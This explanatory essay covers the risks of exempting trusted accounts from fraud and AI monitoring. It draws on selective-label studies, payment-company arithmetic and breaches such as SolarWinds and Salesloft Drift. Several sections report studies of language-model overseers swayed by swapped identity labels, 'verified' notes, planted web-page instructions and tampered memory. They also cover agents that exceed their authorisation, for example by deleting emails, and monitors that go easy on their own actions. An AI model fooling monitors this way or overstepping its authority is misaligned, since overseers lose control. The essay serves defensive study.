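Predictive policing software uses past crime data to decide where to send officers, who then collect more of the data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and the only officer goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes future visits more likely. When the crime rate is 10% in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the share of patrols going to the second approaches 100%. When the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn started with.

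Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with figures for two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Adding residents' crime reports, which arrive whether or not an officer is present, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The feedback loop in predictive policing runs in the opposite direction in a monitor that learns to trust accounts. Police find crime where they patrol, so they patrol there more, and the software overestimates that neighbourhood's share of crime. When reviewers find nothing wrong with an account, the monitor sends them less of that account's activity and may underestimate its risk. In both cases, the less-watched neighbourhoods or accounts produce too little data to correct the estimate.

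Ensign and colleagues' remedy was to discard a larger share of the incidents that officers find in heavily patrolled areas. That works only if officers still sometimes visit less patrolled areas. Likewise, if reviewers never check an account, there are no results to reweight. Customer complaints, like residents' reports of crime, can expose fraud that no reviewer saw.

### Why accuracy tests miss the fault

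A company may miss the problem when it tests its monitor, because the test's labels come from the same reviews. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random. An algorithm that predicts well for released defendants may therefore predict badly for those kept in jail.

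At the payment company, the accounts without standing approval send four bad payments a day, and the checker catches 3.6 of them on average. Suppose the checker has learned to pass the suppliers, and an intruder in one supplier's account is sending 20 bad payments a day. If the company tests the checker only on the accounts it still reviews, it will measure a catch rate of 90%, but the true rate is 3.6 out of 24, or 15%. Adding the supplier payments to the test and labelling them all legitimate would make the results more misleading, because the test would count the intruder's payments as correctly passed.

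Real companies seldom know how much fraud they have missed, but a simulation can record all of it. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulates a New York food delivery platform in which some couriers steal orders. The simulator records which couriers are thieves, but the AI agents taking the test see only the company's ordinary records. When an agent submits a list of accounts to ban, its score counts the losses those bans prevent, including losses from fraud the platform never detected. A test that relied on the platform's own fraud labels would leave those losses out.

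Late labels cause a similar error on real platforms. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) checked 20 accounts that its detection method had flagged and found that all 20 had since lost access, many in later fraud cases. A test run at the time of flagging could have counted such accounts as false alarms.

A stricter target doesn't solve the problem. *REFINE* (2026) trains an AI agent to dismiss false alerts and counts its accuracy only if it catches every threat in the data. If the data labels a real attack as a false alarm because an analyst mistook it for one, an agent could dismiss the same attack and still meet this target.

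Statistical methods can correct for selective checking, but a full exemption violates their assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that analysts can recover an algorithm's true performance if the choice of which cases to check depends only on recorded information and every kind of case has some chance of being checked. The first condition often fails in medicine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from heart tracings, notes that doctors order further tests partly because of information the model doesn't have. Fully exempting an account violates the second condition because its cases have no chance of being checked.

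Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed another correction that uses differences between decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, so their cases include outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. A company could similarly compare strict and lenient reviewers, but only for alerts that reach a reviewer.

Retraining on the surviving labels can add to the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose decisions also change how people behave, as when fraudsters learn which accounts pass easily. In the worst case, retraining once on only the accepted cases can produce a model that differs from one retrained with labels for every case by as much as the range of possible models allows.

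### When a clean history is good evidence

An account's history is still useful evidence. A supplier that has sent 10,000 legitimate payments is less risky than one that opened its account yesterday, and ignoring the difference would bring back the false alerts that made exemptions attractive. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions in place of missing labels, because experts who consistently agree are probably right. This is reasonable if the experts judged the cases independently, but less so if each reviewer dismissed an alert because the previous one had.

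Past reviews support passing an account today if its behaviour is stable and the same person or organisation still controls it. Old reviews cannot show that either condition still holds, because a supplier may have since started padding its invoices, or someone may have stolen the account's password.

Deng (2026) proves a version of this point in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*. A company's records up to today could fit two possible worlds, one where every payment the system is now approving automatically is honest and one where every such payment is fraudulent. The outcomes of today's payments have not arrived, so the records are identical in both worlds, and the company cannot calculate from them which world it is in.

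The company therefore has to assume a limit on how fast risk can change. Deng's method uses random audits to calculate an upper limit on the past error rate, then adds an allowance that grows with the age of the evidence. Suppose a company tolerates fraud in 1% of automatically approved payments and assumes that the rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. If its audits are 30 days old on average, the allowance is 0.3 points, so the upper limit on the past rate must be no more than 0.7%. At 100 days the allowance reaches the full 1%, and even a history with no fraud no longer justifies automatic approval.

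History can support a lot of automation when conditions are stable. Deng simulated audits on three sets of financial data, assuming that risk did not change over time, and the method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. An allowance for gradual changes in risk may suit a supplier whose finances worsen over several months. It suits an account takeover badly, because a stolen password can make a safe account dangerous within minutes. A company that set its allowance high enough to cover takeovers could never rely on history.

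## Do language-model overseers defer to trusted identities?

Some monitors are language models, which read a description of an action and reply with a verdict. A language model can be lenient towards an account it has never seen before because the description contains a reassuring name or a claim that someone has approved the action, whereas the statistical monitor in the previous section needed 191 clean reviews before it stopped checking an account. Researchers have mostly measured this leniency in models that answer questions or assign work to other models, and only a few experiments have tested monitors directly.

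### How identity reaches the model

Suppose the payment company replaces its checker with a language model that reads a short text about each payment. The text for the $18,400 payment might include the supplier's name and a label such as "strategic partner". The company may also give the model written rules, such as to treat long-standing suppliers as low risk. Such a rule is an exemption, even though it isn't on any list of exempt accounts.

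A model can also get claims about identity from stored notes. Many AI systems keep a memory between sessions or pass summaries from one model to another. The model may read that finance has approved a supplier's new bank details, with no way to tell who wrote the note or whether the approval still holds. An intruder who can write to the memory can add such a note.

A model may have learned in training to give more weight to text that appears to come from an official source, even when no names, rules or notes favour an account. An administrator can read and edit a prompt, but has to test the model to find this tendency.

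### TrustFork

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports TrustFork, the largest recent experiment on displayed identity. In each test, a model called the orchestrator receives a user's request and divides the work among subagents, which it chooses from four other models. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so the subagents it picks make every change.

One of the four subagents has private instructions to ignore a risk, carry out an attack or seek more control, while the other three serve the user. The dangers include hostile instructions hidden in web pages, malicious add-ons and tampered memory notes.

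The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent. Depending on the test, the label hides the subagent's identity, names its model, gives its tier (a top "frontier" model or a cheaper "efficient" one) or states whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The labels are true in some tests, and in others the researchers swap them without changing the underlying models.

Mao and colleagues tested 1,890 tasks, 63 for each of 30 scenarios. The 63 tasks cover every combination of seven ways of showing identity, three risky goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult. They ran every task on 16 systems, each combining an orchestrator model with a harness, the software that carries messages between the models and runs their commands. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator consulted the required number of subagents.

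#### What the 72% is a share of

The main result is that the risky subagent "captured" authority in an average of 72.0% of runs where some evidence contradicted its advice. In a captured run, the orchestrator still adopted that advice or let the subagent carry out the work. Mao and colleagues calculated the percentage separately for each of the 16 systems and then averaged the results.

The figure is therefore not a share of all runs. It also includes runs in which the labels hid every identity, so it doesn't measure deference to names. In one such run, a subagent obeyed an instruction planted in a web page and deleted a file. A second subagent, assigned to check the work, read the same page and obeyed the same instruction. The orchestrator accepted both reports without knowing which model had written either.

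The labels' effect is clearer in tasks where contradicting evidence had arrived. In those tasks, orchestrators adopted the risky advice 58.0% of the time when the labels named the true models, and 69.9% when the researchers had swapped two of the names. The false names added about 12 percentage points to an already high rate, so much of the problem seems to be that orchestrators are slow to revise their decisions, whichever model is advising them.

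The rate of capture ranged from 48.0% for the model Minimax-M3 under a harness called OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 under another called OpenCode. Minimax-M3 had a rate of 77.7% under OpenCode, so the harness can matter a great deal even when the model is the same. Mao and colleagues report that capture was most common in the systems that ended with the least harm. This is true of the two Kimi systems, but Minimax-M2.5 under OpenClaw ended with the most harm and also had a high capture rate, 90.9%.

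Some of these rates may rest on few runs. The paper separately lists 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. If the rates measure the same event, there were fewer than 50 captured runs per system.

#### What the labels changed

The family labels had the biggest effect. In the eight systems that used OpenCode, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels gave the correct family relation and in 74.6% when they reversed it. The share of tasks in which the risky response governed the work rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

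Part of the difference may come from the mix of models behind the four labels. Each task uses a fixed mix, but tasks with true labels don't always have the same mix as tasks with reversed ones. Mao and colleagues illustrate the effect of labels with three pairs of runs, and the mix changed along with the label in all three.

When orchestrators had to consult all four subagents, the share of tasks in which they adopted an unsafe claim fell from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk reached the final state of the files fell by only about five points. Among tasks in which one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Some of the extra subagents' responses supported the risky advice.

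#### The judge

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether evidence contradicted a response and whose advice the orchestrator had followed. To check its judgments, two experts rescored 96 runs and a third settled their disagreements. The model agreed with the experts about captured authority in 89 of the 96 runs (92.7%). Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. This agreement is good, but not high enough to draw strong conclusions from small differences between systems. The model also saw the displayed labels when it decided who held authority, so the labels could have influenced its judgments as well as the orchestrator.

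TrustFork tests orchestrators rather than monitors. An orchestrator has a task to finish and chooses whom to rely on, whereas a monitor only decides whether an action should go ahead. The results are a reason to test monitors for the same weakness, but they don't show how often monitors would err.

### Hiding identity and proving it

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hid the identity cues in the list of subagents and in their replies. In the second, attestation, a program confirmed which model was behind each label and reported to the orchestrator that the identity was genuine. The third required a fresh read-only check before every change to the files. The table shows how much harm remained at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse.

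| Harness | No defence | Identity hidden | Identity attested | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding identity helped most consistently across Mao and colleagues' eight scores, which also covered problems such as missed risks and late checks. It improved 20 of the 24 combinations of score and harness. However, final harm rose slightly under two of the three harnesses, which suggests that noticing more risks does not necessarily prevent more damage.

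Attestation increased final harm under all three harnesses, though by only 0.2 points under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to attestation leaving the identity cue in place and making it more credible. That fits the harm scores, but attestation also improved six of the eight scores under Pi. They did not report how any of the defences changed the rate of captured authority, so the explanation is a plausible guess based on results from one model.

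Forcing a check before each change improved six of eight scores under OpenCode and Pi, but worsened six under OpenClaw. It also increased the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

These results matter for proposals to give AI agents digital credentials that other agents can verify. Credentials help prevent one agent from impersonating another. But the risky subagent in TrustFork can be exactly the model that its label names and still have harmful instructions, which proof of identity wouldn't reveal. It also wouldn't reveal that an intruder had taken over a supplier's mailbox. Proof of identity is useful for finding the right record of what an account may do, but it can't show that a particular action is safe.

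### The same text from a different source

Language models can abandon a correct answer when a wrong one is attributed to a "verified" source, even if nothing supports that label. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions and then added a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. Seven of the models changed between 45% and 88% of their previously correct answers to wrong ones. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

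In all five models tested with different wordings of the note, the "verified" version changed the most answers and a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer changed the fewest. Most of the eight models also followed the source more often than they followed a user who claimed to be an expert.

In some of the models, Kumar and Chopra then identified one pattern of internal activity associated with endorsement by a source and another associated with endorsement by a user. When they removed the source pattern from three models, agreement with a wrong source fell by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, while agreement with a wrong user changed much less. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore barely reduce its deference to official-looking sources.

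Following a verified source is often reasonable, because such sources are usually right. But it is risky for a monitor, because an attacker can type the word "verified" as easily as anyone else.

Source labels can also count against an author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on sensitive topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, each time with a different description of the author or none, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. When the same statements were attributed to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics.

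In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. In its written reasoning, the model expected a Chinese person to take the opposite view. A monitor that reasoned this way would judge whether an action matched what it expected from the account, and an intruder who knew enough about the account could imitate that behavior.

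Before 2025, researchers had found that language models used as judges often preferred their own writing and gave higher marks to answers with references, even invented ones. But three of the four models that Germani and Spitale later tested agreed less with a statement when told that they had written it. Labels can also change the reasons a model gives. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared literary passages with the authorship labels correct and then reversed. When the labels were reversed, the models' explanations gave opposite assessments of the same features.

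These experiments all compare one piece of text with another, but monitors often have to compare a written claim with data, such as a supplier's explanation with a table of its payments. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tested a similar conflict with four fairly small models. The models received motion-sensor readings that indicated one activity, such as walking, and a statement from the user claiming another, such as sitting at a desk. The models chose the user's answer in roughly 90% to 100% of cases.

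Deference to the user explains only part of this. When the data were health measurements with clear labels and a normal value for comparison, the preference for the user disappeared or reversed. In 55% of cases, one model chose the answer that the measurements supported, and in 15% it chose the user's. One of the four models also had no training in following instructions or pleasing users, yet it nearly always ignored the motion readings. The models probably could make little sense of the raw numbers, so the user's sentence was the only evidence they could use. A company whose monitor reads unlabelled columns of transaction data next to a fluent explanation may have the same problem, and could reduce it by describing the data in words.

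### Experiments on monitors

Two of the available studies test monitors directly. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested eleven language models that decided whether to approve risky actions, each presented with a claim that someone had authorised it. The experiment kept the action and the claim the same but removed the words that marked the claim as unverified.

This can easily happen by accident. Suppose one agent at the payment company records that, according to the supplier, the finance director approved the $18,400 payment, and that nobody has confirmed this. A second agent shortens the note to "approved by the finance director", and the monitor reads only the short version.

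Monitors approved more actions when the warning mark disappeared. The increase was statistically clear in seven of the nine monitors built on openly downloadable models. Both monitors that ran on a provider's servers also approved far more, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had approved only 6% of the actions while the mark was visible. But only five of the eleven monitors responded strongly to the mark. The other six already approved many of the risky actions when they could see it, so preserving it would have made little difference. More cautious monitors did not solve the problem, because they refused safe requests along with risky ones.

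Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied models that check their own actions. Across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, a monitor failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when the action appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own turn than when the same action was presented in a new conversation as a user's submission for review. Stating that the same model had produced the action did not by itself cause the leniency.

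Deleting names from the prompt would not remove this bias, because it comes from the model's position in the conversation. Starting a new conversation for each check is more promising. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written in advance, which the monitor treats as somebody else's work, so a monitor can do well on the test and still be too easy on its own actions when in use.

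Neither experiment ran the most direct test of whether language-model monitors exempt trusted accounts, which would be to show a monitor the same action from a trusted and an untrusted account and compare how often it escalates each.

### Why a monitor needs to know who is acting

A monitor that saw no identities at all could not do part of its job, because whether an action is authorised depends on who takes it and what their principal has allowed. A finance director may be allowed to approve a transfer that a trainee is not, even if the two requests are identical.

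Checking only for harm can miss unauthorised actions, because some of them are harmless. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes some of them itself. The deleted emails are advertisements, so she loses nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions.

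The researchers built 286 tasks from cases like this and ran each on 24 combinations of model, settings and harness. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so about as often when the action caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%). A monitor that scored only harm would have had no basis for flagging the violations that caused no direct harm, though the study tested agents, not monitors.

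A monitor without good information about authority can also block legitimate work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined tools that try to detect when outside text, such as a web page, has influenced an agent's action. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, one tool flagged authorised and unauthorised actions alike. Another blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions. Changing the thresholds helped only partly, because settings that caught more unauthorised actions also flagged more authorised ones.

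### Scoring the action first

Splitting the decision into two steps is one way to use identity without letting it excuse a dangerous action. First, a model scores the action without seeing the account's name, status or past approvals. Then an ordinary program looks up what the account is allowed to do, in a record that the account cannot change. The program can send an action to a reviewer, but it can't cancel an alert from the first step.

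For the $18,400 payment, the scoring model would receive the amount, the time and the fact that the account had never paid this destination before. If it gave the payment 83 points, a reviewer would see the payment no matter how trusted the supplier was. A $900 payment might score only 20, but the program would still escalate it if the record showed that the account had no authority to use that budget.

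*ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor for AI agents that uses something close to the second step. An operator can record what authority a task needs, and only the operator's own channels can change that record, so attacker-controlled text cannot widen that authority. The record can only make decisions stricter. The nearest evidence for the first step is TrustFork's trial of hidden identities, which involved an orchestrator. TrustFork's judge also scored the subagents' responses before seeing any names, but Mao and colleagues did not compare it with a judge that saw the names from the start. None of these studies tests the two steps together.

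A test of the design would need to measure its drawbacks. If the record can never cancel an alert, the payment company would again face the 120 false alerts a day that led it to exempt its suppliers. It could allow a few narrow exceptions, such as regular payments to one known bank account up to a fixed limit. Each exception would be a standing approval, but an administrator could read it, and it would not cover a payment to a new account.

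Blind scoring can also lose useful evidence. In the test of alert-sorting models described in the previous section, one model caught fewer attacks without information about identities. The second step could restore some of that information, provided it could only raise the suspicion score. Removing the name also may not hide the account's identity, as with a statistical monitor.

The second step also depends on a record of what accounts can actually do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of three coding agents with the results each setting allowed. The OpenCode harness has a "Plan" mode that stops its main agent from using the normal file-editing tool. The agent could still edit files by running commands, and Plan mode allowed the same 537 results as the ordinary "Build" mode. A program that relied on the mode's name would have treated the agent as more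 restricted than it was.

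## What goes wrong when an exempted account is compromised?

Suppose an intruder takes over one of the payment company's trusted suppliers, and 10% of the supplier's payments are soon bad. The earlier calculation used a rate of 1 in 100,000 for suppliers. At 10%, the chance that a flagged payment is bad becomes

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.018) = 0.83

About five in six alerts about this supplier would now be correct, up from one in 2,200. Its 120 payments a day, which used to produce two or three false alarms, would now produce about 13 alerts, 11 of them correct. But reviewers would see none of these, because the company exempted the account when nearly all its alerts were false.

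### How the damage builds up

The first problem is that people mistake a lack of alerts for evidence of safety. The checker raises no alert on 98% of good payments and 10% of bad ones, so when it passes a payment from a reviewed account, the odds that the payment is bad fall to about a tenth of what they were. It never raises an alert on payments from an exempted account, so the lack of one leaves the odds unchanged. A manager who sees six months without an alert may still think that the supplier has a good record.

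Staff can also get used to activity that would look alarming elsewhere. In March 2026, a thief stole an API key, a code that lets a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR (2026) reports that the thief used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR had not set an exemption, but its staff ignored the heavy use and odd error messages because these were normal during its very large tests. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, with no spending limit, so there was no bill or cap to alert staff.

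Without alerts, someone outside the monitoring team has to notice the compromise, such as a supplier who finds a strange payment when closing the quarter's books. This lengthens the exposure time, the period between the compromise and its discovery.

Other systems may also rely on the same account. The payment company's purchasing system might let a supplier change its own bank details, and an AI agent might act on the supplier's messages. If each system accepts the supplier's login as proof of who is acting, the intruder gains permissions that the people who set the exemption never considered.

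The exemption can also slow the investigation. In 180 days, the supplier sends 21,600 payments, of which 2,160 are bad. If the company logged them, the checker could flag about 2,330 for review, including nine-tenths of the bad ones. Without a log, investigators would first have to rebuild the list from the bank's records. Even a complete log may expire. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that on many plans Google keeps its logs of outside apps' access to company accounts for six months by default, about as long as the intrusion in this example.

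All of this makes an exempted account more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. The checker would flag nine out of ten bad payments from a stolen ordinary account and none from a stolen exempt one. Accounts with special access to AI models attract thieves for a similar reason. In May 2026, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly for access to the most advanced models. OpenAI planned to require stronger logins from June 2026 for users who verify their identity to use more permissive cybersecurity models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords*. If thieves can find out which accounts are exempt, the exemption raises the chance of a compromise, and a company that estimates this chance from earlier years will set it too low.

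### Three intrusions through trusted connections

In the following three cases, intruders used something the victims had already approved. The public record shows what that trust allowed them to do, but it doesn't prove that a monitor's exemption was decisive in any of the cases.

#### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and governments used to manage their computer networks. In 2020, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion's updates. Customers trusted the updates because they came from SolarWinds and carried its digital signature, and up to 18,000 installed them. The intruders then broke further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of nine US federal agencies.

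The exemption is clearest in the SolarWinds case, where the company's support pages had advised customers to exclude Orion's folders from antivirus scanning. Scanning might not have caught the malicious code anyway, because it was new and had a valid signature. The first altered updates went out in March 2020, and nobody publicly identified them until December.

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the code while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later said an early clue was a second phone registered to an employee's account. The intruders went unnoticed inside trusted software until they used an ordinary login, which FireEye still checked.

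#### Salesloft Drift

Many companies had connected Drift, a website chatbot sold by Salesloft, to Salesforce, the service where they keep records about their customers. The connection relied on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without entering a password. Such a token is a standing approval that works for anyone who holds it. The connection therefore lacked a check, each time the token was used, that Drift was still the one using it.

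SecurityWeek (2025) quotes Salesloft's finding that an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account, where it kept its code, from March to June 2025. The intruder later stole the tokens of Drift's customers and used them to steal Salesforce data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates these thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

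One of them was Cloudflare, the internet security company whose mail filter appeared earlier. According to Cloudflare's timeline (2025), the intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it over several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare began its response on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, 11 days after the intruder got in and six days after the data was copied. In a public notice on 20 August, Salesloft had asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, had not told them that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft said only that it had "detected a security issue", without explaining what first exposed the intruder.

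The stolen data could give the intruder access to other systems, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied text, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder's main aim was to collect such credentials. Their warning on 26 August covered only the connection between Drift and Salesforce, but two days later they told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen, because the intruder had also accessed a very small number of Google email accounts.

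The surviving logs helped the victims. The intruder deleted the job that had copied Cloudflare's data, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from its logs. It could not have done this if logging had been turned off for Drift's activity, the way the Exchange bypass turns off logging of an account's activity in mailboxes.

Cloudflare does not report that any monitor exempted Drift or suppressed an alert about it. It now recommends watching for large data exports and logins from unfamiliar places, and admits that logs of activity between outside services can be hard to capture. This suggests limited monitoring of such connections. However, a company with no suitable monitor would have missed the theft just as one with an exemption would.

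#### Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. At least one of its employees had used a work account to sign up for AI tools from Context.ai, a small company whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant them on a company Google account. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, and Vercel did not address this claim in its own bulletin. If the claim is right, Vercel did not require a review before an employee could give an outside tool such wide access.

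Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and used that to reach the employee's Vercel account and some of Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then read settings that a limited number of customers had stored without marking them as sensitive. Such settings often include passwords and keys for other services. These customers were exposed through a tool they had no dealings with. Trend Micro adds that OAuth tokens keep working after a user changes a password, and that companies rarely audit an app once they have approved it.

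The length of the intrusion is uncertain. Trend Micro first put it at 22 months, then corrected this to about two months, counting from a malware infection at Context.ai around February 2026 to Vercel's disclosure on 19 April. That period covers both companies, and Vercel has not said when the attacker first entered its own systems.

Vercel's bulletin also does not say how the attacker was discovered. Context.ai had detected and stopped an intruder in March, but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken its users' tokens. Two possible warnings came from outside the companies, though neither is known to have led to the discovery. One Vercel customer said OpenAI had notified him on 10 April of a leaked key he had stored only at Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single report and does not prove Vercel knew of the intrusion then. TechRadar's *'We've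 identified a security incident'* reports that, the day before the bulletin, a seller on a criminal forum advertised what he claimed was Vercel's data.

No published account describes a Vercel monitor that exempted the employee or the AI tool, so the case is weak evidence about exemptions from monitoring, though it is good evidence that one approval can let an intruder move through several companies.

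### When the supplier itself turns

The intruders in these cases exploited trust that someone else had earned. A supplier can also earn trust in order to abuse it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can show reliability, the person seeking trust benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or useful service. In some situations, that person then benefits from choosing to "cash in" on the reputation.

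An exemption can make stealing more profitable than honest business, as an example with invented figures shows. A supplier earns $300,000 a year from honest business with the payment company, and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. If that business continues indefinitely, it is worth $300,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $3 million, to the supplier today. The supplier could instead steal $20,000 a day until the company finds out and ends the relationship. If the company reviews the supplier's payments and finds out after 10 days, the supplier gets only $200,000. If the company has exempted the supplier from review and takes 180 days to find out, the supplier gets $3.6 million, which is more than the honest business is worth.

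The supplier's motives are the same in both cases. Reviews gave it a reason to behave well, and the exemption took that reason away.

The figures also show why a dishonest supplier might behave well for years. If it needs two clean years to qualify for the exemption, the later theft is worth about $2.9 million today, compared with $200,000 for stealing at once, and it earns honest income in the meantime. Its record over those two years would look exactly like an honest supplier's.

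This reasoning assumes, among other things, that the company is unsure of the supplier's motives. If the company knew that the supplier would steal whenever it gained by doing so, the company would learn nothing from good conduct. If their dealings also had a known end, the supplier would cheat in the last one, so the company would refuse to trust it then. Good conduct in the second-to-last dealing would therefore earn no later trust, so the supplier would cheat in that one too, and the same argument runs back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, re-examined a finite game in which similar reasoning had ruled out reputation effects, and found that a little uncertainty about what the players wanted was enough to make a reputation worth building.

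The supplier must also expect enough future income to be worth protecting. One that expects to go bankrupt in a month has about $25,000 of honest income left to lose, so it would gain by stealing even if the company reviewed its payments. Unlike a supplier that planned the fraud long in advance, it may have intended to stay honest until its finances failed. If the supplier expected a fine or prison sentence that it counted as a loss of more than $600,000, it would do better by staying honest, even with the exemption.

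Finally, the company can't withdraw its trust until it notices the betrayal. If it notices quickly, the supplier can exploit its reputation only once, but a supplier exempt from review can keep exploiting it every day for six months.

### When does an exemption pay?

The payment company can compare what an exemption saves with what it adds to the cost of a compromise. Exempting the fifty suppliers removes 120 false alerts a day. Each alert takes a reviewer five minutes, at $60 an hour, so the exemption saves $600 a day, or $219,000 a year.

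Now suppose that a compromised supplier account costs the company $20,000 a day. If the company discovers the compromise after 180 days instead of 10, the extra 170 days cost $3.4 million. The exemption breaks even when the yearly chance of compromise for each account is

$219,000 ÷ (50 × $3,400,000) = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

That is about one compromise among the fifty suppliers every 15 or 16 years. If compromises happen more often, the exemption loses money on average. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

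| Assumption | Yearly saving | Extra cost of each compromise | Break-even chance per account per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $219,000 | $3.4 million | 0.13% |
| Each alert costs $10 of a reviewer's time instead of $5 | $438,000 | $3.4 million | 0.26% |
| Each false alert also costs $20 in delays | $1,095,000 | $3.4 million | 0.64% |
| The thief takes $2,000 a day | $219,000 | $340,000 | 1.3% |
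| The company discovers the compromise after 30 days | $219,000 | $400,000 | 1.1% |
| The company discovers the compromise after a year | $219,000 | $7.1 million | 0.06% |

The daily loss of $20,000 is hypothetical, but the thief who stole METR's key used more, about $29,000 of credits a day.

The break-even chance also depends on how busy an account is. Exempting a supplier that sends 120 payments a day saves about $4,400 a year, but exempting one that sends 12 saves only about $440. If a thief could take $20,000 a day from either account, the break-even chance for the quieter supplier would be ten times lower, at 0.013%. The best candidates for an exemption are therefore busy accounts with low payment limits, and an account that sends a few large payments is a poor candidate even if its record is perfect.

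#### Compared with a higher threshold

Raising the alert threshold for trusted accounts saves nearly as much as exempting them, at much less risk. A loss of $20,000 a day is roughly one bad payment a day. The checker flags 90% of bad payments at the normal threshold, so if discovery takes 10 days on average, reviewers must recognise only about one in nine of the bad payments it flags. At the higher threshold and the same rate of recognition, discovery takes about 22 days, and each compromise costs about $250,000 more than under normal review. The company still saves about $217,000 a year on review, so the higher threshold saves money overall unless each account's yearly chance of compromise is above about 1.7%.

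Going from the higher threshold to a full exemption would save only another $2,200 a year and would make each compromise last more than five months longer. That change saves money overall only if each account's yearly chance of compromise is below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000, and few companies could be confident that it is.

#### What the calculation leaves out

Even without a takeover, the exemption keeps reviewers from seeing about 20 bad supplier payments a year that the checker would have flagged. If reviewers would have recognised one in nine as bad, and each was worth $18,400, missing those would cost about $40,000 a year and lower the original break-even chance to about 0.11%. If they would have recognised all of them, as the earlier examples assumed, the loss would be about $363,000 a year, and the exemption would lose money even if nobody ever took over an account.

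The calculation also treats each compromise as a separate event. If all fifty suppliers used the same outside software, one theft of tokens could expose them all, as happened to Drift's customers, and the extra cost of $170 million would come all at once. If that event had a 0.13% chance of happening each year, the average loss would be the same as from fifty independent risks of 0.13% each, but the company might not survive a year in which it happened.

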